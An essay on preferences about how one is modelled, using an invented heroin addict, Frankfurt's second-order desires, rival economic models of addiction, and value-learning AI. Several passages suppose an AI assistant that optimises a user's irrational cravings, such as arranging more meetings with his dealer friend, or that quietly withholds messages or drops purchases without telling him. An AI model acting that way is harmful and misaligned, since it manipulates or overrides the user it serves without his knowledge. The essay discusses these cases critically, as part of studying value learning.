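# Preferences about how one is modelled: addiction, bias and what a value-learning AI should count as a person's wants

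## The reluctant addict and the system that learns what people want

People care how others interpret what they do. A father who snaps at his children after a sleepless night would rather they put it down to tiredness than conclude that he dislikes them. This is a modelling preference, a preference about how someone else interprets one's behaviour. Such preferences now matter in practice because engineers build AI systems that infer what people want from their choices, words and feedback, and then act on it. Addiction is the usual test case because many addicts keep taking a drug while trying to quit, and it is far from obvious whether an observer should treat the drug-taking or the attempt to quit as evidence of what they want.

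### One man's behaviour

Martin, an invented but fairly ordinary case, has used heroin for six years. When he runs into a certain friend, or gets off the bus near the flat where they used to inject together, he starts to crave heroin and usually buys some within the hour. One Monday morning, in a calmer moment, he rang a clinic and enrolled in a methadone programme (methadone is an opioid that doctors prescribe in place of heroin). He deleted the friend's number the same week. On a Friday three weeks later, he met the friend by chance and bought heroin again. The following Monday, he kept his appointment at the clinic.

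Many real patients behave like this. *Implementation of strength-based case management for opioid-dependent patients* describes a trial of 297 people at emergency departments, of whom 289 had used heroin in the previous 30 days and 214 had come in mainly to seek detox. In a European survey that *Craving in Opioid Use Disorder* summarises, 27% of patients on maintenance treatment said they still used heroin. But only one in six of those who took illicit drugs on top of their treatment blamed uncontrolled cravings, so Martin resembles some of these patients but probably not most.

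The friend and the flat are realistic too. In *From Abstinence to Relapse*, a small interview study at a compulsory rehabilitation centre in Changsha, China, 12 of 18 drug users reported urges while they were abstinent. Some said drug-related surroundings triggered the urge, and one felt it just before getting married. Researchers can log such cues as they happen. In *Implementing real-time assessments of substance use cravings, triggers, and mood*, people involved with the justice system answered phone surveys three times a day, and anyone who reported a craving then said what had triggered it, who they were with, where they were and what they were doing. Suppose an observer has a complete and accurate log like that for Martin, along with his bank statements and everything he has said to the nurse.

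### Two readings that fit

The log may show that Martin wants heroin, at least when he buys it, and wants other things more on other days. Alternatively, it may show that he does not want heroin at all and sometimes fails to resist it.

| What Martin does | "He wants heroin" | "He does not want heroin but fails to resist" |
|---|---|---|
| Buys heroin after meeting the friend | The meeting woke the want, and he acted on it | The meeting set off a craving, and it beat him |
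| Goes straight home on a day without cues | He wanted something else more that day | Nothing got in the way of what he wants |
| Enrols at the clinic | On Monday morning he wanted treatment | He did what he has wanted all along |
| Deletes the friend's number | On that day he wanted a quiet week | He was guarding against his next failure |
| Tells the nurse "I don't want this any more" | True when he said it, false by Friday | True when he said it and still true on Friday |

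The readings in both columns fit every row. They also lead to the same prediction for next week, that he will probably buy if he meets the friend and will probably turn up at the clinic if he does not. Two people who hold different readings of Martin can agree about every date, sum of money and word he spoke. They disagree only about whether heroin was what he wanted on Friday evening, which neither of them saw.

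Many people will feel that the last two rows favour the second reading. A man who deletes a number looks like a man who knows his own weakness. But the first reading covers that row as well, by letting his wants change from day to day, and whoever finds this strained is relying on a view of what people are like that they did not get from Martin's log. (The difficulty is general, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved.)

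People supply that view without noticing. In one experiment from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), 50 participants saw a character go to a doughnut shop more often than to a vegetarian café and then judged which he preferred. Besides counting visits, they considered how he seemed to plan and allowed for the possibility that he ended up at the doughnut shop against his own longer-term preference. This makes the second reading of Martin the natural one for human observers. It does not show that the reading is correct, and a machine does not start out with the same habits of interpretation.

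### What a value learner has to decide

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person wants from evidence such as choices, words and feedback, and then acts on what it has inferred. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes the problem of building one in the same two steps, learning human values and then acting in accordance with them.

Programmers have reason to make a machine learn goals because people cannot write them down well enough. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives the example of a very capable system told to cure cancer. Nothing in that instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. A programmer can ban both, but the system will keep searching for the best way to meet the goal as written, and it may find another method that nobody thought to ban. Soares compares this to recognising cats in video. Nobody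 can write a rule by hand that identifies cats, so engineers train a system on labelled examples, and they could try the same indirect approach with what people value.

A full value learner of this kind was hypothetical when Sotala and Soares wrote, but partial ones are now common. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Social media feeds rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, and Brown (2026) notes in *Recommended Selves* that the user's past behaviour weighs most in that prediction.

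Suppose Martin has an AI assistant that handles his messages, money and diary, and on a Friday the friend writes to ask whether he is around tonight. The two readings of the same log lead to opposite actions. On the first reading, a helpful assistant shows him the message at once, makes sure there is cash in his account and, if the reading is taken to its conclusion, gets him the drug. On the second, it keeps the drug away from him by holding the message back until morning, suggesting a bus that does not pass the flat and perhaps offering to ring the clinic.

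The assistant has no obvious way to avoid choosing between the readings. If it does nothing special, the message arrives as usual, which is more or less what the first reading recommends. If it gives each reading some weight, the choice depends on the weights, and something has to determine them. It could do as Martin says, but on Friday evening he tells it to find the money, and on Monday morning he tells it never to do that again, whatever he says on a Friday. Watching him for longer may not help. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Observation to Intervention* that, for one simple kind of bias, a person who misperceives how things turn out can act exactly like a person in a different environment who perceives it accurately, however long the observer watches. Their theorem is about perception, not craving, but the assistant faces a similar problem with Martin.

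A commercial assistant would refuse to buy heroin because it is illegal, whatever it inferred about Martin. But it would face the same choice with cigarettes, betting apps and late-night scrolling, where legality doesn't settle the question.

Both mistakes do harm. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI system trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for their values and then optimise for them. In Martin's case, the system would detect that he reliably buys after seeing the friend and arrange for them to meet more often. The opposite mistake is to treat a real want as a weakness. For example, an assistant might drop wine from someone's shopping without telling them, although they like it with dinner and are content to like it.

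### Kinds of preference, and kinds of evidence for them

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses. When Martin pays forty pounds for heroin on Friday, he reveals that he prefers the heroin to the money. His enrolment reveals that he also prefers treatment to a free morning, so his revealed preferences already conflict. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that revealed preferences don't distinguish between impulse, social pressure, addiction and values. They point out that somebody who puts work before family looks the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from other people.

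A stated preference is one that a person reports, as when Martin writes "I want to stop" on the clinic's intake form. Statements let him say exactly what he thinks of his Friday evenings. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared statements with past choices as evidence of people's preferences between lotteries. The 267 participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's choices, another received the written instructions, and each predicted what the participant would pick in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. Two past choices were enough to predict as accurately as the written instructions did.

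That is decent evidence that people struggle to put their preferences into words. It is less relevant to Martin, because Ellis and Huang scored both copies against what the participants later chose. By that standard, the best model of Martin is whichever one predicts Friday's purchase, and both readings do. A result from their second run, with GPT-5.4, is closer to his case. When choices and instructions pointed to different answers, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions, which Ellis and Huang connect with how the two companies train their models. So developers already influence whether a model follows what people do or what they say, whether or not they mean to.

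Statements also tend to cover only what somebody thought to ask about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) used data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Features the survey left out, such as length and formatting, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as measures of the seven qualities were. Specific remarks were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. An intake form with questions for Martin about heroin but none about the friend would probably miss a good deal in the same way.

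"Revealed" and "stated" describe the evidence for a preference. Preferences also differ in what they are about. A first-order preference is about the world or one's own actions: at the bus stop Martin wants heroin, and on Sunday he wants to see his sister. A higher-order preference, or meta-preference, is about one's own preferences. On Monday Martin wants not to want heroin. Brown's standard example of someone who fails to follow a higher-order desire is the addict who tries to quit and fails, an example that goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Both kinds of preference can be stated or revealed. Martin states a first-order preference when he texts the friend that he wants to get high, and he arguably reveals a higher-order one when he deletes the number.

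A modelling preference is a higher-order preference about how one's behaviour is interpreted. Martin would like the assistant not to count his Friday purchases among the things he wants. Sotala describes a simpler case, from a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing they will receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray anyway and end up with fewer treats. An observer who went by results would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala presumes that they would not like to have their preferences modelled that way, though the experimenters did not report how the children reacted. Adults can take the wish further. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner imagines a smoker changing an AI's code so that smoking does not count as a real preference.

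Wanting to be rid of a craving is different from wanting others to disregard it. Martin would be glad to lose his craving, but he wants the doctor at the clinic to take it fully into account when she sets his methadone dose, because too low a dose would leave him worse off. He wants the assistant to disregard the same craving when it decides what to do with the friend's message. Whether he wants the craving counted depends on how the model of him will be used.

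To treat Martin well, a value learner needs answers to two questions. One is what makes a want a person's own. If Martin's wish on Monday to be free of heroin should outrank his craving on Friday, there must be a reason besides the approval of doctors and relatives. The reason cannot be that the wish came later, since Friday comes after Monday as often as before it. Nor can it be that the wish is stronger, since on Friday the craving is stronger.

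The other question is how a system could learn and use Martin's own view of how to read him. The obvious method is to ask him, but on Friday evening he may answer that this is what he really wants and that the assistant should forget what he said at the clinic. That is also a modelling preference, and he may mean it. Even if his answer were settled, someone would still have to work out how it should change the way the system draws conclusions from his behaviour. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner lists both steps, eliciting higher-order preferences and translating them into changes to the learning procedure, among the unsolved problems of value learning.

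## Second-order desires and which wants belong to the person

Most philosophers who ask what makes a want a person's own begin with Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Watson reprinted it in *Free Will* (1982) with a critical essay of his own. Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having wants about their own wants, and he used the example of drug addicts to show why this matters.

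### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt uses "desire" where an economist would use "preference", so his second-order desire is a higher-order preference about a first-order one. A first-order desire may be weak, unconscious or in conflict with others, so a man can want heroin and want to abstain at once. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that moves them to act. This differs from an intention, since Martin may fully intend to go home on Friday and still end up buying.

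Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what craving is like. The physician wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly lock it away before the craving arrives. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act, so the physician has no second-order volition in favour of the drug. The philosopher Greenspan describes an opposite case from her own years as a smoker. She wanted to stop acting on the desire to smoke, but she would have been content to keep the desire if she could have dropped the habit just as easily.

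Frankfurt then describes three addicts. They have the same physical addiction, and all of them will take the drug whatever they think about it.

| Addict | What he wants | Which desire he wants to be moved by | Which desire is his own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | To take the drug, and also to abstain | The desire to abstain | The desire to abstain |
| Willing | To take the drug | The desire to take it | The desire to take it |
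| Wanton | To take the drug, and perhaps also to abstain | He doesn't care | Neither more than the other |

Frankfurt grants that both of the unwilling addict's desires are literally his, but argues that by identifying with one of them, the addict makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the other. He can therefore meaningfully claim that a force other than his own drove him to the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt calls any creature without second-order volitions a "wanton", a category that includes animals, small children and possibly some adults. A wanton addict may plan cleverly to get his drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

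A second-order volition need not be wise or good. Frankfurt says that people may form these volitions capriciously and on no moral basis.

On Monday Martin is an unwilling addict. Friday is harder to classify. He may still want his desire to abstain to determine what he does, but fail to act on it. He may stop caring for a few hours, or he may want to be moved by the craving, which would make him a willing addict until Saturday morning. Frankfurt also allows for people whose second-order desires conflict. If they cannot resolve the conflict, they have no second-order volition, and neither of the competing first-order desires is decisively theirs.

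### Ranking one's own rankings

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974), and the economist Amartya Sen, in *Rational Fools* (1977), gave the idea a more formal shape. Suppose Martin has two options for the evening, heroin (*h*) and abstaining (*a*). Leaving ties aside, he can rank them in two ways:

- R1: *h* above *a*
- R2: *a* above *h*

A meta-ranking is a ranking of R1 and R2 themselves. Unwilling and willing addicts both act on R1, but the unwilling addict ranks R2 above R1, while the willing addict ranks R1 on top. A wanton has no meta-ranking. With three options (heroin, methadone, neither) there are six possible rankings, so a person's views about them can be more fine-grained. Martin might most like to prefer taking neither drug, accept preferring methadone, and object only to the two rankings that put heroin first. Sen wanted meta-rankings mainly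 for ethics, so that a person could act on one ranking while holding that another would be morally better. He did not require the meta-ranking to be complete.

The notation shows that purchases reveal R1 but not the meta-ranking, since the willing and the unwilling addict both buy. It also cannot describe Frankfurt's physician, who would like to have the craving but still abstain. Describing him requires ranking combinations of a preference and an outcome.

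A recent economic model does rank such combinations. Hayashi (2024), in *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice*, begins with a person who says she wants to acquire a taste for complex music. If she dislikes it now, then by her present lights her later choices will be bad ones, so why pay for lessons? If she likes it already, she has nothing to acquire. Hayashi's answer is that her present self judges that her later self would be happier with the taste, and cares about that later self. In each period she therefore ranks triples: what she consumes now, how the rest of her life goes, and which preference she hands to her successor. Under two axioms her utility takes the form

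U(now) = W(consumption now, φ(U(later)))

Here U(later) is the later self's welfare measured by her own preference at that time, φ is the present self's rescaling of that welfare, and W combines the rescaled welfare with today's consumption. The rescaling depends on both her current preference and the one she is choosing for later, so it represents how the woman, who now dislikes the music, values a later life in which she loves it.

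This model lets us ask how much money, or how many mornings at the clinic, Martin would spend to become someone who prefers to abstain. But one of the two axioms, dynamic consistency, guarantees that the later self acts on exactly the preference the earlier self chose. The model therefore cannot represent a man who acquires the preference for abstaining and then gives in to a craving. It can only treat him as having acquired a different preference. Hayashi adds that an outside observer could not separate the scale on which the person conceives of her later welfare from the rescaling she applies to it.

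Neither Hayashi's triples nor Sen's rankings explain why the higher ranking should have authority over the lower one. They record that Martin has both.

### The regress

Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that higher-order desires have no such authority.

1. In Frankfurt's account, a first-order desire is more truly a person's own when a second-order volition backs it.
2. A second-order volition is itself a desire.
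3. People can be indifferent to their second-order desires, or alienated from them, just as they can with first-order ones.
4. So a second-order volition can make a craving or an aversion the person's own only if the volition is already the person's own.
5. By Frankfurt's account that would take a third-order volition, which would need a fourth, and so on.
6. The series either never ends or stops somewhere for no good reason.

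If this is right, a desire does not count as what a person really wants merely because it is about another desire. In Watson's terms, adding Martin's Monday wish to the conflict only increases the number of contenders.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, and the examples for it are good. In the lecture notes *Free Will XII*, Holton borrows Jeanette Kennett's example of someone who wants to want strawberries because it would be socially useful. Holton also imagines a hypnotist who implants a second-order desire. If a hypnotist made Martin want to be moved by his craving, few people would conclude that heroin had become what Martin himself wants. Appealing to third-order desires does not help, since the hypnotist could implant one of those too.

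### Identification, valuing and policies

Frankfurt anticipated the regress of ever-higher desires and tried to stop it. He wrote that when a person identifies himself *decisively* with a desire, he settles the matter at every higher level at once, so the question of a third-order desire no longer arises. Watson objected that this was either arbitrary or an admission that decisive commitment, rather than a higher-order desire, makes a desire the person's own. If commitment does this, a person can commit himself directly to a course of action without having a desire about a desire.

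Frankfurt later moved some way in that direction. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* he compared identification to the point at which someone repeatedly checking a sum accepts the answer and expects no further trouble. Holton points out that this comparison does not suit inner conflict, where a person expects plenty of further trouble and embraces one desire anyway. For that case Frankfurt appeals to a decision, but he does not explain what such a decision is in terms of desires. This stops the regress but leaves the central notion unanalysed. The reply is also little help to people who never become wholehearted, presumably including many addicts.

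Watson's own proposal replaces levels of desire with a distinction between valuing and desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may have an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees nothing to be said for doing it, so he doesn't count the urge as even a weak reason to act. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would say, when calm and not deceiving himself, make up a good and defensible life. An addict acts unfreely when the craving moves him independently of those values.

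This gives Watson an answer to the regress. A person can disown one value from the standpoint of others, but he cannot disown them all at once, because he would have no standpoint left from which to judge. Watson also thinks Frankfurt had the order of explanation backwards. When Martin rang the clinic, he was probably asking himself what to do, and may not have considered which of his desires should win. Once he had judged treatment worthwhile, he had a reason to want his desire for it to prevail.

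Watson's distinction separates two ways of rejecting a desire that a meta-ranking treats as the same. He contrasts a celibate, who thinks sex worth having but another life better still, with a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. The celibate gives up something he values, while the other man believes he loses nothing. Someone who thinks a desire worthless still has a reason to relieve the discomfort it causes, but cold showers or tranquillisers would do that just as well as satisfying the desire would. If Martin sees his desire for heroin as worthless, methadone deprives him of nothing. If he is more like the celibate, a fair account of what he wants has to include the high as a real good that he has decided to give up.

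It is hard to say which judgements are the person's own. Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, describes a man with a puritan upbringing who judges, even at his calmest, that sex is sinful. Watson had already said that attitudes absorbed from one's upbringing are not values, but the puritan's judgement passes the test of being made in a cool moment. Sripada suggests that the man might finally learn where he stands through raw lust. A craving can distort judgement in the other direction, in favour of what is craved. Watson concedes that some desires affect what a person calls good for as long as they last, so Martin may sincerely call heroin worthwhile on Friday night and at no other time. (Attempts to specify better conditions for judging belong to the theory of idealised preferences.) Holton reports that Watson later also conceded that people freely do some things because they are fun, even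 though they do not think them best.

David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), accepted that valuing matters but defined it using Frankfurt's second-order desires. On his account, to value something is to desire to desire it. His thoughtful addict desires the euphoria without valuing it, because he wants to be rid of the desire. This account needs no separate faculty of evaluation, and it explains why values tend to motivate people. But it turns Watson's rival account back into a second-order one, so the hypnotist case is again a problem. It also seems to imply that the physician values the drug and that Kennett's socialite values strawberries. Lewis's defenders can answer that these two want the new desire only as a means to something else, and can limit valuing to desires that a person wants to have for their own sake. That excludes the physician, but an implanted second-order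 desire could still count as valuing.

Killmister explains in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that Michael Bratman and David Velleman worried that someone might want a desire to move him merely out of depression or ennui, which would satisfy Frankfurt's definition without amounting to endorsement. Bratman looks instead to plans, in particular to self-governing policies, which are standing commitments to treat a given desire, or its object, as a justifying reason when deciding what to do. A policy is more than another competing desire because its function is to settle how a person will deliberate over time. If Martin's policy since the spring has been to give his craving no weight, that policy can still be in force on the night he breaks it. His Monday wish therefore has a claim over his Friday craving, regardless of which came later or is stronger. Bratman also excludes the addict who takes the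 drug only to silence the craving, because that man wants relief and does not treat the drug as worth having.

Killmister objects that people adopt policies in favour of attitudes they themselves think unreasonable. Sally knows that flying is safer than driving, but she has come to see her fear of planes as part of who she is and plans her holidays around it. Bratman's test counts the fear as fully hers and leaves out her own criticism of it. Killmister would distinguish two kinds of endorsement, thinking an attitude reasonable and taking it as a reason to act. Sally takes her fear as a reason to act without thinking it reasonable. Greenspan's smoking raises a related problem. After several failed attempts to quit, she could have decided in advance that she needed to smoke while writing papers. That looks like a policy, but it might also be self-delusion, a way of ending the conflict by no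 longer considering the costs.

### The willing addict

If the willing addict judges the drug worthwhile, wants to go on wanting it and plans his life around it, the desire is his under all four accounts, so addiction alone does not disqualify a want under any of them. If willing addicts exist, someone who assumed that every addict secretly wants to stop would misread them.

Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, defended Frankfurt's verdicts on a related question, moral responsibility. Sripada argued that neither the unwilling nor the willing addict controls what he does, but only the willing addict expresses himself in doing it, so only he is responsible. Theories that tie responsibility to control must excuse both men. Koepke (2022), in *Responsibility and Addiction*, explains how Sripada specified the cases to get this result. Each man's craving overpowers his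 capacity to resist, but his judgement is otherwise intact. The willing addict has weighed family, friendship and satisfying work and ranked narcotics above them. This ranking reinforces his craving, which would have been enough on its own to make him take the drug.

Koepke doubts that people's reactions to the willing and unwilling addicts show what Sripada thinks they show. Readers can easily picture the willing addict neglecting his children and the unwilling one struggling admirably, and they would then be judging different conduct. So she rewrote the cases to have both men leave young children in danger while they went to get drugs and use them. When she tried these versions on a seminar in 2021, many students still excused only the unwilling addict. Many others blamed both men or neither, and the reasons they gave often had nothing to do with what the addicts valued. A seminar is a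 small and unusual sample, but the result suggests that the intuition is less secure than writers on the subject assume.

Her thesis also discusses the philosopher R. Jay Wallace's earlier worry that addiction may damage the thinking that leads a person to approve of it. Sripada stipulates that this hasn't happened, which is legitimate in a thought experiment but of limited help with actual people. Koepke describes a man who had used heroin since his early teens and had overdosed 30 times by age 34. He refused to stop, called himself sick and called drugs his cure. It is hard to tell whether he had a considered view of heroin or whether the addiction had left him unable to form one.

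This reflects a more general disagreement about whether the origin of an endorsement matters. Frankfurt thought it mattered very little, and held that a willing addict could be fully responsible for taking the drug even if someone else had deliberately addicted him. Watson, in his introduction to the 1982 collection, objected that the contented citizens of *Brave New World* might have all the second-order volitions Frankfurt requires, and admitted that his own account had the same weakness. Accounts based only on how a person's current attitudes fit together give no way to distinguish an endorsement he reached himself from one that someone installed in him. I think this is a serious gap for anyone who wants to rely on endorsement where other people or machines can shape it.

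Sripada himself thinks that what belongs to a person depends on their cares. *Self-expression* defines a care by its effects. Someone who cares about a thing is drawn to it for its own sake, wants to go on caring about it, tends to judge it good, and feels joy or distress as it fares well or badly. McConnell replies that many addicts who are trying to recover care about being high in this sense. One person he quotes, from interviews by Kennett and two colleagues, loved using and would have carried on if not for what came with it. Another said they would never regret taking heroin. By Sripada's test, their relapses express who they are, which McConnell finds hard to accept given how miserable their lives appear to be. He suggests that lasting cares might belong to a person more fully than cares that come and go.

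### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty because he believes he is robbing Jim's owner. He paddles off to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways ask him who is on the raft, he finds he cannot do it. He lies to protect Jim and afterwards blames himself for being weak. Jonathan Bennett brought the case into moral philosophy in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), and Nomy Arpaly, first with Timothy Schroeder and then in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), used it to argue against theories that identify people with what they endorse.

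As Huck paddles away from the raft, he resembles the unwilling addict, with sympathy in the place of the drug. He wants his desire to do his duty to win. He judges that turning Jim in is right, and he would like to be a boy who wanted to do it. Frankfurt's, Watson's and Lewis's accounts therefore all seem to make the sympathy an alien force and the wish to return Jim to slavery Huck's own. Bratman's gives the same answer if Huck has a policy of obeying his conscience. (He drops any such policy soon afterwards, when he decides to do whatever comes handiest.)

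Arpaly thinks this gets Huck wrong. In her reading, he has come to see Jim as a person over their weeks together, though he could not put it in those words, and that is why he fails to betray Jim. She thinks he deserves credit for this, which he could hardly deserve if it had merely happened to him.

Frankfurt's defenders can accept that Huck's sympathy is alien to him and deny that this counts against the theory. Second-order volitions need not be good, so the sympathy can still be far better than his principles. This reply is consistent, but it makes Huck's kindness luck, which few readers of the novel would accept. Sripada's account handles the case more easily, since Huck plausibly cares about Jim whatever he believes about property.

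But if Huck's attachment to Jim can be his own even though he sincerely disowns it, then Martin's love of heroin may be his own too. A rule of siding with what people endorse supports Martin's wish to quit, but it would also have Huck hand Jim over. Siding instead with what they care about underneath protects Jim, but may also count in favour of Friday's heroin. McConnell's suggestion about lasting cares does not clearly distinguish the two cases, because Martin has been drawn to heroin for six years and Huck has known Jim as a friend for a much shorter time.

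Arpaly can separate Huck's impulse to help Jim from a craving for heroin because she thinks Huck is responding to a real reason, Jim's humanity. The craving responds to no comparable reason. But to use that difference, an observer must already hold that Jim's freedom matters more than the property rights Huck believes in. That judgement is correct, but the observer did not learn it from what Huck endorses.

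## What addicts want, according to models and experiments

A craving may point towards something a person values, such as pleasure or relief, or it may drive him to take a drug that gives him neither. Which is true of Martin on a Friday depends partly on how addiction works, and economists and neuroscientists have built rival models of it. The models give different accounts of what he wants when he buys heroin, and therefore of what would help him.

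### A consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, treated addiction as the result of planning ahead. In their model, a person's satisfaction at any moment depends on ordinary goods (*y*), the drug (*c*) and a stock of past use (*S*). Leaving aside what the person spends on running the stock down, it works like this:

satisfaction now = u(*y*, *c*, *S*)

change in *S* = *c* − *dS*

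Here *d* is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. With a harmful drug, a larger stock makes life worse but makes the next dose more attractive. The person chooses the pattern of use that gives the highest total satisfaction over a lifetime, discounting the future at a constant rate. He takes into account the full price of each dose, meaning the money plus the future harm. He is potentially addicted if taking more now leads him to take more later, which happens when a growing stock raises the drug's appeal by more than it raises the full price.

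The model explains several behaviours that look irrational. When past use increases present use strongly enough, use keeps climbing above a certain threshold and falls to zero below it, so strong addictions end abruptly. In this model, failed attempts to quit are experiments by someone looking for a less painful method. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to stop but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that a smoker will stop when he finds a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently larger than the short-term loss.

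In Becker and Murphy's model, Martin wants heroin on Friday, all things considered, and at the clinic he is trying out a method of quitting. He may still be unhappy, since Becker and Murphy accept that many people become addicted because of a divorce or a death, but they think these people would be even unhappier without the drug. Someone who accepted this model would help Martin by making quitting less painful or his life less stressful, and would not hide the friend's message from him.

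It is harder for the model to explain why he deleted the friend's number, because a person who always carries out his plans gains nothing by removing an option.

### A preference that reverses as the moment approaches

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, kept the stock of past use and changed how the person weighs time. At time *t* he maximises

U(*t*) + β[δU(*t*+1) + δ²U(*t*+2) + …]

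where U is satisfaction in each period and δ is ordinary discounting. The extra factor β, which is below 1, shrinks everything that isn't happening now. Suppose heroin on Friday is worth 8 to Martin that night and costs him 10 the next day, with β at 0.6 and δ at 1. On Monday both amounts lie in the future, so he compares 4.8 with 6 and decides to abstain. On Friday the pleasure is immediate, and he compares 8 with 6 and buys. The sizes of the pleasure and the harm are the same on both days.

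People with present bias may or may not anticipate it. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue. According to *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, present bias is a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only if the person is partly unaware of it.

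Gruber and Köszegi also tested whether smokers look ahead at all. They compared the dates on which American states passed cigarette tax rises, and the dates on which the rises took effect, with monthly smoking rates from birth records, which note whether the mother smokes. Smoking fell after a state announced a rise but before it took effect. This is evidence against theories in which smokers ignore the future, but both rational addiction and present bias predict it. The two models differ over how strongly people should respond to near and distant future price changes, but the data were too imprecise to tell which fits better.

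The policy advice differs much more. If smokers are carrying out a consistent plan, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm they do to other people. If smokers are present-biased, it should also count the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi estimate at about $30 a pack, and this raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack. To get this result, they had to choose which of a smoker's conflicting preferences to satisfy. They chose the long-run ones, reasoning that he would vote by these if the tax started tomorrow. That choice is reasonable, but it can't be derived from cigarette sales data.

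### The cost of resisting

Both of these models measure Martin's week by what he takes. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Harmful Addiction*, argued that the options he turns down matter too. Each option has a commitment value, which is what it would be worth if it were the only one available, and a temptation value. Past use sets a weight, σ, on temptation, and for an addictive drug σ grows with use. The value of facing a set of options is

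the highest available (commitment value + σ × temptation) − σ × the strongest temptation available

Suppose abstaining has a commitment value of 10 and no temptation, while heroin has a commitment value of 4 and a temptation of 8. Early on, with σ at 0.5, Martin resists and gets 10 − 4 = 6. After years of use, with σ at 1, he would get 10 − 8 = 2 by resisting and 4 by giving in, so he gives in. In a locked clinic with no heroin, he would get the full 10. Gul and Pesendorfer call consumption compulsive when it differs from what the person would have chosen if he could have committed beforehand.

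In this model, Martin's preferences on Monday and Friday are both his own, and they are consistent because they rank different things. On Monday he prefers an evening without heroin in reach, and on Friday, with heroin in reach, he prefers not to fight the temptation. Commitment also helps a person who would have resisted anyway, because it spares him the effort. In present-bias models, commitment helps only if it changes what he does.

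The two models therefore differ on taxes. Suppose a tax lowers heroin's commitment value from 4 to 1. Martin now resists, because resisting gives him 2 and using gives him only 1, but without the tax he had 4. He has stopped using but is worse off, because the temptation is still there and he gives up more to escape it. A ban that actually removed the drug would help him. Gul and Pesendorfer cite a 2002 poll in Connecticut in which 66% of smokers opposed a 61-cent rise in the cigarette tax, whereas Gruber and Köszegi's model predicts that smokers would vote for one. The poll is weak evidence, because a present-biased smoker who doesn't foresee his own lapses would probably oppose the rise too.

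Gul and Pesendorfer also imagine a man who offers a cigarette to a visitor who has just thrown out his last pack. When his wife objects, he replies that only yesterday's visitor wanted to quit, and that today's visitor accepted the cigarette. Few people would accept this excuse. Gul and Pesendorfer take this as a sign that we ordinarily think of the visitor as one person with one set of interests, and think the offer harmed him. Observing behaviour may not be enough to tell whether they are right. Their paper *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002) reported that the temptation model can produce all the behaviour that present-bias models produce in problems with a finite horizon and finitely many options.

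### Mistakes that cues set off

In all three models so far, Martin picks the option he likes best at that moment. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, deny that he always does. They explain for a general audience a model they had published the year before, in which a person is at any time in a "cold" or a "hot" mode. In the cold mode he does what he prefers, which may include taking the drug. In the hot mode he takes it whatever he prefers. If *p* is the chance of entering the hot mode, then

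chance of use = *p* + (1 − *p*) × chance that he chooses to use when cold

Only the first term counts as a mistake. It rises with past use, exposure to cues such as Martin's friend, and a way of life that makes such exposure likely. Martin knows this when he is in the cold mode, so he has a reason to delete the number.

Bernheim and Rangel base the hot mode on research into dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. When monkeys learn that a signal comes before a reward, their dopamine neurons stop responding to the reward and start responding to the signal, more strongly for larger rewards. The system seems to forecast near-term pleasure. Addictive drugs stimulate it directly, so it learns to forecast far more pleasure than the drug delivers. Some addicts describe their drug use as a mistake even while it is happening. Bernheim and Rangel cite a man who rushed out to find heroin while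 knowing that doing so was disastrous.

A helper who believed this would reduce the cues, offer voluntary treatment, and hesitate to raise the price, because a tax doesn't stop hot-mode use and leaves the person with less money for everything else. But the helper would not treat every purchase as a mistake, because on some evenings Martin may prefer heroin even in the cold mode. The original model also explains little about how people recover without treatment. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* tries to explain this by letting the appeal of the drug decline with age and experience while self-control grows.

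### Wanting without liking

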